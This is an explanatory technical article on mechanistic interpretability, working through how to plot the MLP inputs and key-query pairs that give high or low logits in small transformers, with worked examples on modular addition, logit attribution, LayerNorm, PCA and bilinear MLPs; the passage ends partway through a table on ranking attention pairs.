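# Plotting the MLP inputs and key-query pairs behind high and low logits in a small transformer

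## What are logits, MLP inputs, keys and queries?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, digits or symbols, and scores every token in its vocabulary on how likely it is to come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, until the scores are good. No programmer writes the procedure that the weights carry out, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find that procedure. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, contrast this work with behavioural testing, which looks only at the model's inputs and outputs.

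A small transformer has two kinds of component, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) and attention. The MLP transforms the vector at each position in the sequence. A researcher can collect its input vectors and compare those that give a chosen token a high score, or logit, with those that give it a low one. Attention moves information between positions, and how much it moves depends on how strongly two vectors, a query and a key, match. The researcher can therefore compare pairs that match strongly with pairs that match weakly. In both cases, a feature found only in the high group is a candidate for what that part of the model computes.

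### One sequence through one layer

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The input is always two numbers followed by an equals sign. For "60 70 =", the sum is 130, so the model has to produce 17 at the equals sign. The equals sign is at position 2, counting from 0.

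The first step turns tokens into vectors:

$$x_i = W_E\,t_i + p_i$$

Here $t_i$ is a list of 114 entries, one for each of the 113 numbers and one for the equals sign, with a 1 in the entry for the token at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The embedding matrix $W_E$ is 128 × 114, so multiplying it by $t_i$ selects the column for that token. The vector $p_i$, also 128 long, marks the position. The three tokens are now a 3 × 128 array.

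That array is the start of the residual stream, the vector kept at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. The term comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who stress that the stream does no processing of its own. Because layers only add to it, the final vector is a sum that can be separated into each component's contribution. They also point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. The 128 coordinates therefore have no special meaning individually, so anyone plotting the stream has to choose which directions to plot.

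Next comes attention. This model has four attention heads working side by side, each with its own weights. A head computes three shorter vectors at every position:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i,\qquad k_i = W_K x_i,\qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

These are the query, the key and the value. Each matrix is 32 × 128, so each vector has 32 entries. The head then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$:

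$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{32}}$$

This number is the attention logit. (Nanda and colleagues omit the division in their written equations; it is a constant, and one can fold it into $W_Q$.) There are 3 × 3 of them per head, but a model that predicts the next token must not draw on later tokens. Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, spell out the usual remedy, a causal mask that fixes the weight at zero wherever $j$ is greater than $i$. Over the positions that remain, a function called softmax turns each row of attention logits into attention weights, positive shares that add up to 1:

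$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The head mixes the value vectors in these proportions, and an output matrix $W_O$ (128 × 32) brings the mixture back to the width of the stream. Adding up the four heads gives

$$z_i = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{4} W_O^h \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\, v^h_j$$

The MLP input is the 128-entry vector $z_i$. Mahajne and Moldwin call it the "first-residual state", and *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) calls it $x_{mid}$, the stream in the middle of the layer.

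The MLP works on each position separately:

$$n_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in} z_i),\qquad y_i = z_i + W_{out}\, n_i$$

$W_{in}$ is 512 × 128 and yields 512 numbers, one per neuron. ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero; without it, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. $W_{out}$ (128 × 512) turns the neurons' activations back into a vector the size of the residual stream. The MLP has no access to other positions, so everything it can use at the equals sign is in its input, $z_2$. The third token is an equals sign in every problem, so $x_2$ never changes. Any difference in $z_2$ between "60 70 =" and "3 5 =" must therefore have come through the attention heads, which is a good reason to look at $z_2$.

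Last, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ (113 × 128, leaving out a row for the equals sign) produces the logits:

$$\ell = W_U\, y_2$$

There are 113 of them, one for each possible answer. If the model has learned the task, entry 17 is the largest.

Nanda and colleagues left out layer normalisation, which in most transformers rescales the stream before it enters a layer. Barez and colleagues explain that, for any one input, layer normalisation is approximately a linear map plus a single scaling factor, and one can fold the linear map into the neighbouring weights. The factor varies from input to input, so in a model with layer normalisation the simple sums above hold only up to a scaling factor.

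### Why only differences count

A logit is not yet a probability. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe logits as scores or "unnormalized probabilities", and the second phrase is a little loose, because a logit can be negative. It is the exponential of the logit that is proportional to the probability. Softmax does the conversion here too:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\ell_a}}{\sum_c e^{\ell_c}}$$

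Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, A with a logit of 3 and B with a logit of 1. Then A's probability is $e^3/(e^3+e^1)$, or about 0.88. Adding 10 to both logits doesn't change this probability, because the numerator and denominator both grow by a factor of $e^{10}$. But if A's logit is 5 and B's is 6 on a second input, A's probability drops to 0.27 even though its logit is higher. Someone who plotted only A's logit would mistake the second input for a better example of A than the first.

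With 113 tokens the same cancellation holds, and the ratio of any two probabilities is $e^{\ell_a-\ell_b}$. One logit difference then fixes how the model ranks two tokens against each other, though the probability of either still depends on all the rest. The difference also has a simple geometry. If $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the rows of $W_U$ for the two tokens,

$$\ell_a - \ell_b = (u_a - u_b)\cdot y_2$$

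so it measures how far the final vector lies along one fixed direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) uses this projection as its measure of preference for one token over another, and then splits it among the heads and layers that wrote to the stream. One can go further down, to single neurons. A neuron's contribution is its activation times the projection of its column of $W_{out}$ on the same direction.

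### Attention logits, attention weights, and what a head passes on

The same arithmetic applies to attention. An attention logit depends on one query and one key, but the attention weight depends on every key the query can attend to. A key with a logit of 3 gets a weight of 0.88 if the only other key has a logit of 1, and 0.12 if the other key has a logit of 5. At position 0 the mask leaves only one key, so its weight is 1 whatever its logit. Adding a constant to all of a query's attention logits changes none of its weights, which is why Elhage and colleagues warn that attention logits are not comparable between queries. "Attention score" usually means the value before softmax, but Nanda and colleagues use it for the values both before and after.

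The addition model shows in its simplest form how attention logits become attention weights. The equals sign gives itself only 0.1 to 0.4 per cent of its attention on average, so its attention is effectively split between two keys, and the weight on the first number depends only on the difference between their attention logits.

Queries and keys are themselves only intermediate results. Substituting their definitions gives

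$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{32}},\qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

The QK matrix is 128 × 128 and determines the attention logit for any pair of residual-stream vectors, and therefore which positions the head attends to. The OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, has the same shape and determines what the head passes on from those positions. Both matrices have rank at most 32, so each head responds to only a small part of the residual stream.

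Elhage and colleagues treat a head's QK and OV matrices as separate objects, and one of their examples shows how this separation causes errors. Suppose a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". The QK matrix lets both "in" and "at" attend to "keep". The OV matrix then raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay", regardless of which word attended to "keep". The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. They often found such errors in the heads of one-layer models.

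### Ablation

Researchers test whether a component matters by replacing part of the model's activity and observing the output. This is called ablation. Zero ablation sets the activity to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs, and resampling ablation sets it to its value on another input.

The choice of ablation method can change the result a good deal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value, with no reason to be neutral for the component. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) says that mean and resampling ablation delete the information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserve what is constant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that mean ablation uses a single average activation, while resampling averages the effects of many real ones. If the activations lie on a ring, their mean is in the empty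 middle, a value the model may never produce.

When Nanda and colleagues zeroed the direct path from the MLP input to the logits, so that only the neurons' output got through, accuracy did not change and the loss (the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) rose from 0.00000024 to 0.00000091. With mean ablation it rose to 0.00000073. That path hardly matters, so the logits are close to $W_U W_{out}\, n_2$. But when they zeroed the path that carries $x_2$ around the attention heads, the loss rose to 19.1, while a model giving all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of about 4.7. Because $x_2$ is the same vector on every problem, it holds no information about the two numbers, and mean or resampling ablation would have put the same vector back and changed nothing. The large loss shows that the later weights rely on a constant offset, which someone looking for where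 the model adds 60 and 70 could easily misread.

### What the plots are for

Given the weights, we can compute all of these quantities exactly, but we lack a description of them short enough to reason with. Elhage and colleagues studied one-layer transformers without MLPs and multiplied out the QK and OV matrices into tables whose rows and columns are tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, a single OV table has about 2.5 billion entries. They judged that no algorithmic mystery remained, but that there was still far too much for anyone to hold in their head. They left out MLPs because they had had much less success with them.

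The plots are meant to replace such a table with a rule that predicts the model's output. In the addition model, for example, the query at the equals sign never changes, so for each head the attention logit of a number $a$ is, apart from a constant for position, one entry in a list of 113. Nanda and colleagues plotted these lists and found waves. A cosine and sine of one frequency account for between 92 and 99 per cent of the variation in the list, depending on the head. Three numbers, the frequency and the two coefficients, therefore approximate all 113 entries. Unlike the list, this rule can be tested, because a number whose attention logit fell well off the wave would count against it.

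Small models suit this kind of plotting because a researcher can often run every possible input. Nanda and colleagues' model takes two numbers below 113, which makes 12,769 problems. They trained it on 30 per cent of these and tested it on the rest, and a plot of the full set leaves no unseen case where the rule might fail. Even a toy model can have far more inputs. Mahajne and Moldwin's transformer has a vocabulary of 12 tokens and takes up to eight at a time, which allows about 430 million full-length sequences. But because it has only one layer, each query or key depends only on a token and its position, so 96 queries and 96 keys cover everything its one head can compare.

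A proposed mechanism is easier to check when a correct algorithm for the task is known. For most of what a language model does, nobody knows the correct algorithm, so a proposed mechanism may be real or merely look plausible. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), which covers 46 small models, argues that arithmetic is better suited to this work because at least one exact method is known, along with the cases that strain it, such as a carry that runs through several digits. Researchers can test a proposed rule on those cases. The trained model may still use a different valid method from the one a person would write down, so they have to find out which one it uses.

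## How do you plot the MLP inputs that give a token a high or low logit?

Suppose we want to know what makes the addition model answer 17. Since only logit differences matter, we first pick a second token to compare it with, and 18 is a reasonable choice. The plot will then show only what separates the two tokens, which is sometimes the reason for choosing a particular pair. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, compared "has" with "have" in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. This comparison removes whatever makes a verb likely at that point and leaves mostly what depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. If no second token is an obvious choice, we can subtract the mean of all the logits instead, which also removes any constant added to all of them.

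The next step is to run the model on every input, or on a large sample, and save the MLP input $z$ at the position where the model gives its answer. For the addition model, this yields 12,769 vectors of 128 numbers, each stored with the input pair that produced it.

Each logit difference then splits in two. With $d = u_a - u_b$, the difference between the two tokens' rows of the unembedding matrix,

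$$\Delta = \ell_a-\ell_b = \underbrace{d\cdot z}_{\text{bypasses the MLP}} + \underbrace{d\cdot W_{out}\,n}_{\text{what the MLP adds}}$$

This is direct logit attribution: take what a component wrote to the residual stream, project it on $d$, and ignore anything that later layers do with it. Ferrando and colleagues write out the same sum for a model with many layers, with one term for the starting embedding, one for each attention layer and one for each MLP. The MLP's term splits further into neuron contributions,

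$$d\cdot W_{out}\,n = \sum_k n_k\,(d\cdot w_k)$$

where $w_k$ is column $k$ of $W_{out}$. A ReLU activation is never negative, so the sign of $d\cdot w_k$ settles whether neuron $k$ can only raise the difference or only lower it.

If $d\cdot z$ accounts for nearly all the variation in $\Delta$, the attention heads have already separated the high inputs from the low ones and the MLP adds little. In the addition model, the MLP accounts for most of the variation. The two parts can also both be large and cancel, because a component can write the negative of something already in the residual stream. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads that do this in a four-layer model. Six of the eight heads in the third layer together removed about 90 per cent of what one head in the first layer had written. By direct logit attribution,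 that first-layer head favoured "bottom" over "top" in a sentence about a cupboard, but it favoured "bottom" just as much on unrelated text, so it wasn't using the sentence. In a one-layer model nothing comes after the MLP to erase its output, but the MLP may still erase part of $z$, so it is useful to plot both parts beside their sum.

Finally, we sort the inputs by $\Delta$ and show three groups on the same plot: the highest, the lowest and a random sample of all inputs. Without the random sample, we could easily mistake a common property for a cause. About three quarters of all pairs of numbers below 113 contain at least one even number, so finding one in three quarters of the high group would not be evidence that even numbers raise $\Delta$. The random sample also shows inputs between the two extremes. Only 113 pairs have 17 as their answer and 113 have 18, which leaves 12,543 pairs with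 neither.

```
d = W_U[a] - W_U[b]
for each input s:
    z       = MLP input at the answer position
    n       = ReLU(W_in z)
    bypass  = d · z
    neurons = n * (d · W_out)      # one contribution per neuron
    total   = bypass + sum(neurons)
    save s, z, bypass, neurons, total

compare total with the model's own logit difference
sort the inputs by total and count ties at both ends
high, low = a sample from each end
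rand      = a random sample of all inputs
choose two directions e1, e2
plot (e1 · z, e2 · z) for high, low and rand, coloured by total
```

Comparing the totals with the model's logits partway through catches mistakes early. If they differ by more than a constant, the code is probably missing a bias or a normalisation step.

### The lowest inputs may all be equally low

The count of ties matters more than it seems to. Consider a model whose MLP has one neuron and whose logit difference is

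$$\Delta = 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)-2$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two coordinates of the MLP input. The neuron adds them and subtracts 1, and its output weights multiply the activation by 4. A constant of −2 favours the other token.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Neuron's activation | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +2 |

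The token with the higher logit changes where $\Delta = 0$, along the line $x_1+x_2 = 1.5$. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the first token has the higher logit only when both inputs are true, so the neuron is an AND gate. One analysis of a trained transformer also found an approximate AND gate.

On or below the line $x_1+x_2=1$, the neuron is off and $\Delta$ is exactly −2. On a grid of 100 × 100 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, 5,050 points tie at this value, while only 1,275 have a positive $\Delta$. If the file lists the points in order of $x_1$ and the sort keeps ties in their original order, the hundred lowest points will all have $x_1=0$. A reader could wrongly conclude that a low logit difference requires $x_1=0$, when (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) are just as low. The highest points don't have this problem, because $\Delta$ keeps rising to a single maximum at (1, 1). An accurate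 plot of the low group gives the number of tied points and shows a random sample of them.

A smoother activation function doesn't fix this. GELU, which many language models use, resembles ReLU but dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. In this example it would turn the plateau into a shallow trough whose lowest value, about −2.7, lies along the line $x_1+x_2=0.25$. The hundred lowest points would all be close to that line, which has nothing to do with AND.

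### What LayerNorm changes

The addition model has no layer normalisation (LayerNorm). Models that do have it apply this function to the stream before the MLP and again before the unembedding:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The division by $\sigma$ is the part that one cannot fold into the neighbouring weights.

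The neurons' activations should be computed from the normalised $z$, which is also the version to plot to show what the MLP responds to. The bypass still carries the raw $z$. Both parts of $\Delta$ are then divided by the $\sigma$ of the final vector, so they still add up exactly, apart from a constant. But $\sigma$ can differ between inputs, so the division can change their ranking, and the sorting should use the model's actual logit difference, not the sum before division.

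With normalisation, a component's attribution no longer equals the effect of removing that component. Suppose the final vector is (3, 4), the normalisation only divides by the vector's length, which is 5, and $d$ is (1, 0). The logit difference is then 0.6. A component that wrote (0, 4) gets an attribution of zero because it wrote nothing along $d$. But removing it changes the vector to (3, 0), which has length 3, so the logit difference rises to 1.

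Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this discrepancy for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. On average, direct logit attribution differed from the effect of removing a head's output from the final vector by 49 per cent of that effect's typical size. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model while replacing each $\sigma$ with a fixed number, and in that copy the error was zero. Its loss was about 0.07 higher than that of a copy fine-tuned for the same number of steps with LayerNorm (3.08 against 3.01). If you are training a small model yourself, it is simpler to leave LayerNorm out from the start.

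### Four plots

When a problem has two varying inputs, the obvious plot is a heatmap with one input along each side and $\Delta$ as the colour. For the addition model, this is a 113 × 113 grid that covers every input pair. Pairs with the same answer lie along a diagonal that wraps round the edge, so for 17 against 18 we should expect a bright diagonal next to a dark one. The heatmap shows which inputs give a high or low $\Delta$, but not how the MLP produces the difference. Two models that compute the sum in quite different ways could produce nearly the same heatmap. Plotting the bypass and the MLP's part separately narrows down the possible computations a little. With three or more varying inputs, the plot has to hold some of them fixed or average over them.

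A scatter plot shows each MLP input as a dot coloured by $\Delta$. It can reveal whether the high inputs form one cluster or several, and whether a straight line would separate them from the low ones. But the plot has only two dimensions, while the addition model's stream has 128. Any gap between groups in the plot also exists in the full space, but groups that overlap in the plot may still be far apart in a direction it leaves out.

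The dots also leave the space between them blank. If the AND model received only zeros and ones, its scatter plot would have four dots, three low and one high, and would not show where the boundary runs. You can fill in the space by running the MLP and the unembedding on a grid of made-up vectors and drawing contours of $\Delta$. For the AND model, $\Delta$ is constant in a triangle at one corner, and beyond it the contours are evenly spaced parallel lines, with −1, 0 and +1 at $x_1+x_2 = 1.25$, 1.5 and 1.75. Mahajne and Moldwin draw similar maps for their transformer, whose residual stream has only two dimensions. They plot the probability of each of the 12 tokens across the plane, make another map of the most probable token, and overlay the model's real vectors.

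The plot needs to show the real vectors, because a grid includes many points that no input produces. In a 128-dimensional residual stream, the contours also depend on the values chosen for the other 126 coordinates. If the model has LayerNorm, the MLP's output depends on the direction of the centred vector and hardly at all on its length, so the contours of the MLP's contribution to the logit are rays on any plane through the origin. The normalisation produces these rays whatever the neurons have learned.

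The last kind of plot is also a heatmap, with one map per neuron. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) gives a method for language models doing arithmetic. The method records a neuron's activation for every pair of operands, calculates how much the neuron's output weights favour each number token, and multiplies the activation by the value for the correct answer's token. The product is the neuron's contribution to the correct answer on each problem. The multiplier depends on the correct answer in each cell, whereas a map for a fixed logit difference multiplies every activation by the same $d\cdot w_k$.

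With these maps, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* sorted 91 per cent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator into simple types. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists the types as neurons that respond to a range of values, a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal operands, and neurons that promote a small set of results in division. For most types, ablating the neurons reduced accuracy more on problems that fit the type than on other problems, so the patterns in the maps correspond to something the model uses.

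Without the multiplication by the output weights, the map shows only when a neuron is active. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) plots mean activation against the digits of the two operands for neurons in Llama 3 8B, and finds that some respond to particular operand digits and others to digits or ranges of the result. Such plots are useful for guessing what a neuron responds to, but a very active neuron can have little effect on $\Delta$ if $d\cdot w_k$ is near zero. A researcher with 512 maps to examine should rank them by how much the contribution varies between inputs, because a large contribution that never changes cannot separate high inputs from low ones.

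### PCA and the choice of directions

The scatter plot needs two directions, and the usual way of finding them is principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the mean $\bar z$ from every vector and computes the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)(z_i-\bar z)^{\top}$$

The eigenvector of $C$ with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which the vectors vary most, and the eigenvalue is the variance along it. Each later eigenvector, in order of decreasing eigenvalue, is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Plotting the vectors' components along the first two eigenvectors gives the two-dimensional projection that keeps the most variance.

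That calculation doesn't use $\Delta$. Suppose the MLP inputs vary independently in three directions, with variances 100, 25 and 1, and the logit difference depends only on the third. The first two components hold 125/126 of the variance, or 99.2 per cent. High and low inputs are evenly mixed on a plot of those two components, and a reader who saw 99.2 per cent in the caption could reasonably conclude that the MLP input doesn't separate them. Mahajne and Moldwin describe the loss of important information in dimensionality reduction as a limit on extending their plots to larger models.

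The variance in a direction can even change without changing what the model computes. In a model without LayerNorm, we could multiply everything written to the third direction by 100 and divide every weight that reads from it by 100. The outputs would stay the same, but the variance in that direction would be 10,000, and PCA would put it first with 98.8 per cent of the total.

The remedy is to choose directions with $\Delta$ in view. The simplest way is a least-squares fit, which finds the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

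$$\sum_i\left(\Delta_i - w\cdot z_i - b\right)^2$$

One then plots $w\cdot z$ on the horizontal axis and, for example, the largest principal component of what remains on the vertical axis. In the three-direction example with a linear logit, $w$ points along the third direction, and the colours change smoothly from one side of the plot to the other. For the AND model on its square grid, $w$ points along (1, 1), and a plot of $\Delta$ against $w\cdot z$ shows the plateau and the bend where it ends.

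With 128 coordinates and 100 inputs, a linear fit can almost always find a direction that separates the high group from the low group perfectly, even if the labels are shuffled, so the plot should show inputs that the fit hasn't used. A linear fit also misses symmetric relationships. If $\Delta = z_3^2-1$ and $z_3$ is distributed symmetrically around zero, the best slope is zero even though $z_3$ determines $\Delta$ completely, whereas a quadratic fit would find the relationship. In a ReLU model, one can also skip the fit and use the rows of $W_{in}$ for the neurons whose contributions vary most, since the MLP uses those directions.

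### Bilinear MLPs, where the directions are exact

For one type of MLP the quadratic form comes straight from the weights, and there is nothing to fit. A bilinear MLP has no ReLU. Each neuron takes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them:

$$m(z) = P\left[(Wz)\odot(Vz)\right]$$

It is a stripped-down version of the gated MLP in most current language models, which passes one of the two sums through a nonlinear function first. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what follows. If $p_k$ is column $k$ of $P$, and $w_k$ and $v_k$ are now the neuron's rows of $W$ and $V$, the MLP's part of the logit difference is

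$$d\cdot m(z) = \sum_k (d\cdot p_k)(w_k\cdot z)(v_k\cdot z) = z^{\top}Qz$$

The matrix $Q$ says how much each pair of input coordinates contributes when multiplied together. One can replace $Q$ by its symmetric part without changing any output, and a symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$. Therefore

$$z^{\top}Qz = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot z)^2$$

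Eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues are directions that raise the logit difference, and those with negative eigenvalues lower it. There are no cross terms, so each direction's contribution is exact. The eigenvectors with the most positive and most negative eigenvalues are natural axes for a scatter plot. Biases can be included by adding a coordinate to $z$ that always equals 1.

AND looks different in this form. The function $4x_1x_2-2$ gives −2, −2, −2 and +2 at the four corners, just as the ReLU neuron did, and

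$$4x_1x_2 = (x_1+x_2)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2$$

so the eigenvalues are 2 along (1, 1) and −2 along (1, −1). At (1, 0) the two squares are both 1 and cancel. At (1, 1) they are 4 and 0. Between the corners the two models differ, and at (0.5, 0.9) this one gives −0.2 where the ReLU model gave −0.4. Because the terms are squares, (−1, −1) scores as high as (1, 1). A plot of "high" inputs for a bilinear MLP can therefore contain two opposite groups, and averaging them would give something near zero.

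Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on small image classifiers (not transformers), where an eigenvector can be viewed as a picture. They trained the models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and used each digit's unembedding direction as $d$. For the digit 5, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were large enough to matter. The top two positive eigenvectors matched the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5, in slightly different places, and the next two matched the bottom part. The top eigenvectors of separately trained models had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, which suggests that the pictures are not accidents of a single training run. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01 per cent.

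They also tested the method on a task with a known answer, from a public interpretability challenge. A classifier had to answer "True" if an image resembled one particular picture of a 1 or its negative, and "False" otherwise. They retrained it with a bilinear layer, since their method doesn't work on the original network, and decomposed the logit difference between True and False. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and its eigenvector was enough to do the task. It responded to both the picture and its negative because the input's dot product with the eigenvector is squared. Two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seemed to fit quirks of the training images. This is good evidence that the method recovers a rule when the rule is quadratic, which is a favourable case.

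For language, they trained a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The unembedding directions are less useful for the middle layers of a deeper model, so they took their output directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. One output feature raised the logits of words such as "good" after a negation like "not". Its matrix $Q$ had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activated both eigenvectors about equally, so their terms cancelled, while sentiment together with negation activated mainly the positive one. This is the same arithmetic as $4x_1x_2$. Those two eigenvectors reproduced the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. They say they cherry-picked this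 circuit.

A broader test covered this model and two larger ones with 162 and 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's activation, and two gave more than 0.75 for most features, counting only inputs where the feature was active. These numbers depend heavily on the autoencoder. Training it 16 times as long raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error changed by only about a tenth. So the eigenvectors are exact for any direction you supply, but a poor choice of direction can make a simple layer look complicated. Pearce and colleagues add that an eigenvector may not have a single meaning, and that the eigenvectors must be perpendicular even if the model's features are not.

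Removing the nonlinearity raises the loss only slightly. On TinyStories, the bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337, against 1.321 for SwiGLU, a common gated MLP, after training on the same amount of data. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) builds on this work and makes the attention bilinear too.

Most existing models are not bilinear, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that no such exact representation exists with a nonlinear activation. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the nonlinearity from the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama by fine-tuning it on 400 million tokens. Its loss ended up about 0.05 above that of a copy that kept the nonlinearity. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* is therefore a little too strong in saying that a bilinear MLP has to be trained from scratch. Another option is to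 leave the model as it is and put the quadratic form in the analysis tool, as *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) does with language-model activations.

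## How do you find the key-query pairs with high and low attention logits?

An attention logit depends on two vectors, so we sort pairs of vectors instead of single vectors as we do for MLP inputs. The logit is $s=x^{\top}W_{QK}\,y/\sqrt{d}$, where $x$ is the residual-stream vector at the attending position, $y$ is the vector at a position it may attend to, and $d$ is the dimension of the query. The logit is bilinear, meaning it is linear in $x$ when $y$ is fixed and linear in $y$ when $x$ is fixed. So if $x$ is the sum of two vectors, the logit is the sum of the logits each would give alone with the same $y$.

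### Four tables for one head

In the first layer of a small transformer, each vector is a token embedding plus a position vector. Let the query come from token $a$ at position $i$ and the key from token $b$ at position $j$, so that $x=e_a+p_i$ and $y=e_b+p_j$. Multiplying out gives

$$\sqrt{d}\,s=\underbrace{e_a^{\top}W_{QK}e_b}_{\text{token–token}}+\underbrace{e_a^{\top}W_{QK}p_j}_{\text{token–position}}+\underbrace{p_i^{\top}W_{QK}e_b}_{\text{position–token}}+\underbrace{p_i^{\top}W_{QK}p_j}_{\text{position–position}}$$

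Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, a task small enough to tabulate in full. Each model has one layer, one head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. With 64 tokens and 4 positions, there are 256 possible queries and 256 possible keys, which makes 65,536 pairs. The attention logits for all these pairs can be computed from four tables with 4,624 entries in total.

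| Table | Size | What one row shows |
|---|---|---|
| Token–token | 64 × 64 | Which key tokens score high for one query token |
| Token–position | 64 × 4 | Which key positions score high for one query token |
| Position–token | 4 × 64 | Which key tokens score high at one query position |
| Position–position | 4 × 4 | Which key positions score high at one query position |

We sort the entries within each row, because a query's attention is divided among the keys in its row. It helps to first check how much the entries vary within a row, because a table whose rows are nearly constant hardly affects attention, however large its entries are. To rank the key tokens for a query with token $a$ at position $i$, we add row $a$ of the token–token table to row $i$ of the position–token table. We rank the key positions in the same way, using the other two tables.

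A head can rely almost entirely on the position–position table. Elhage and colleagues found a few such heads in their one-layer models, including one that attends to either the present token or the previous one. They explain how a head can do this when the position vectors are sinusoidal. If $p_i=(\cos\omega i,\ \sin\omega i)$ and $W_{QK}$ rotates this plane by the angle $\omega$, the entry for positions $i$ and $j$ is $\cos(\omega(i-j-1))$, which peaks at $j=i-1$. On a heatmap, this appears as a diagonal stripe just below the main diagonal.

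The split into four tables is partly arbitrary, because we could add some vector $m$ to every token embedding and subtract it from every position vector without changing the model's output. This would add $m^{\top}W_{QK}e_b$ to column $b$ of the token–token table, which can reorder the keys in every row, and the other tables would change to compensate. So we need a convention before we can say that a head responds to tokens or to positions. Gross and colleagues move the average position vector into the token embeddings. Their models' output is read only at the last position, so they can also add that position's vector to every query token, which reduces the four tables to two.

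The rows of the resulting token table are almost alike, and along each row the attention logit rises with the key number, by 1.236 per step on average. Since $e^{1.236}\approx 3.44$, a number gets about 3.4 times the attention weight of the number one below it. The entries of the position table have an average size of only 0.31. When Gross and colleagues set that table to zero, mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, so the order of the four numbers has practically no effect on the result.

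Other models can complicate this method. If the queries and keys have bias terms, the query bias adds an amount to each logit that depends only on the key, and we can include it in the tables. The key bias adds the same amount to all of a query's logits, so softmax cancels it. LayerNorm divides each sum $e_a+p_i$ by its own $\sigma$, so the four terms no longer have a fixed scale. In later layers, the residual stream also contains the output of earlier heads, and the number of terms grows quickly. For those layers, it is usually easier to run the model on real sequences, save the vectors, and sort the pairs that occurred by logit.

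### Ranking pairs across queries

Ranking all the pairs in one list and looking at the top fails, as a small example shows. We have two queries, A = (2, 0) and B = (0, 2), and three keys, and we ignore the scaling by $\sqrt d$. We then add (3, 0) to every key.

| Query | Key (0, 1) | Key (1, 0) | Key (1, 1) | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.06, 0.47, 0.47 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.47, 0.06, 0.47 |
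| A, after adding (3, 0) to the keys | 6 | 8 | 8 | 0.06, 0.47, 0.47 |
| B, after adding (3, 0) to the keys | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.47, 0.06, 0.47 |

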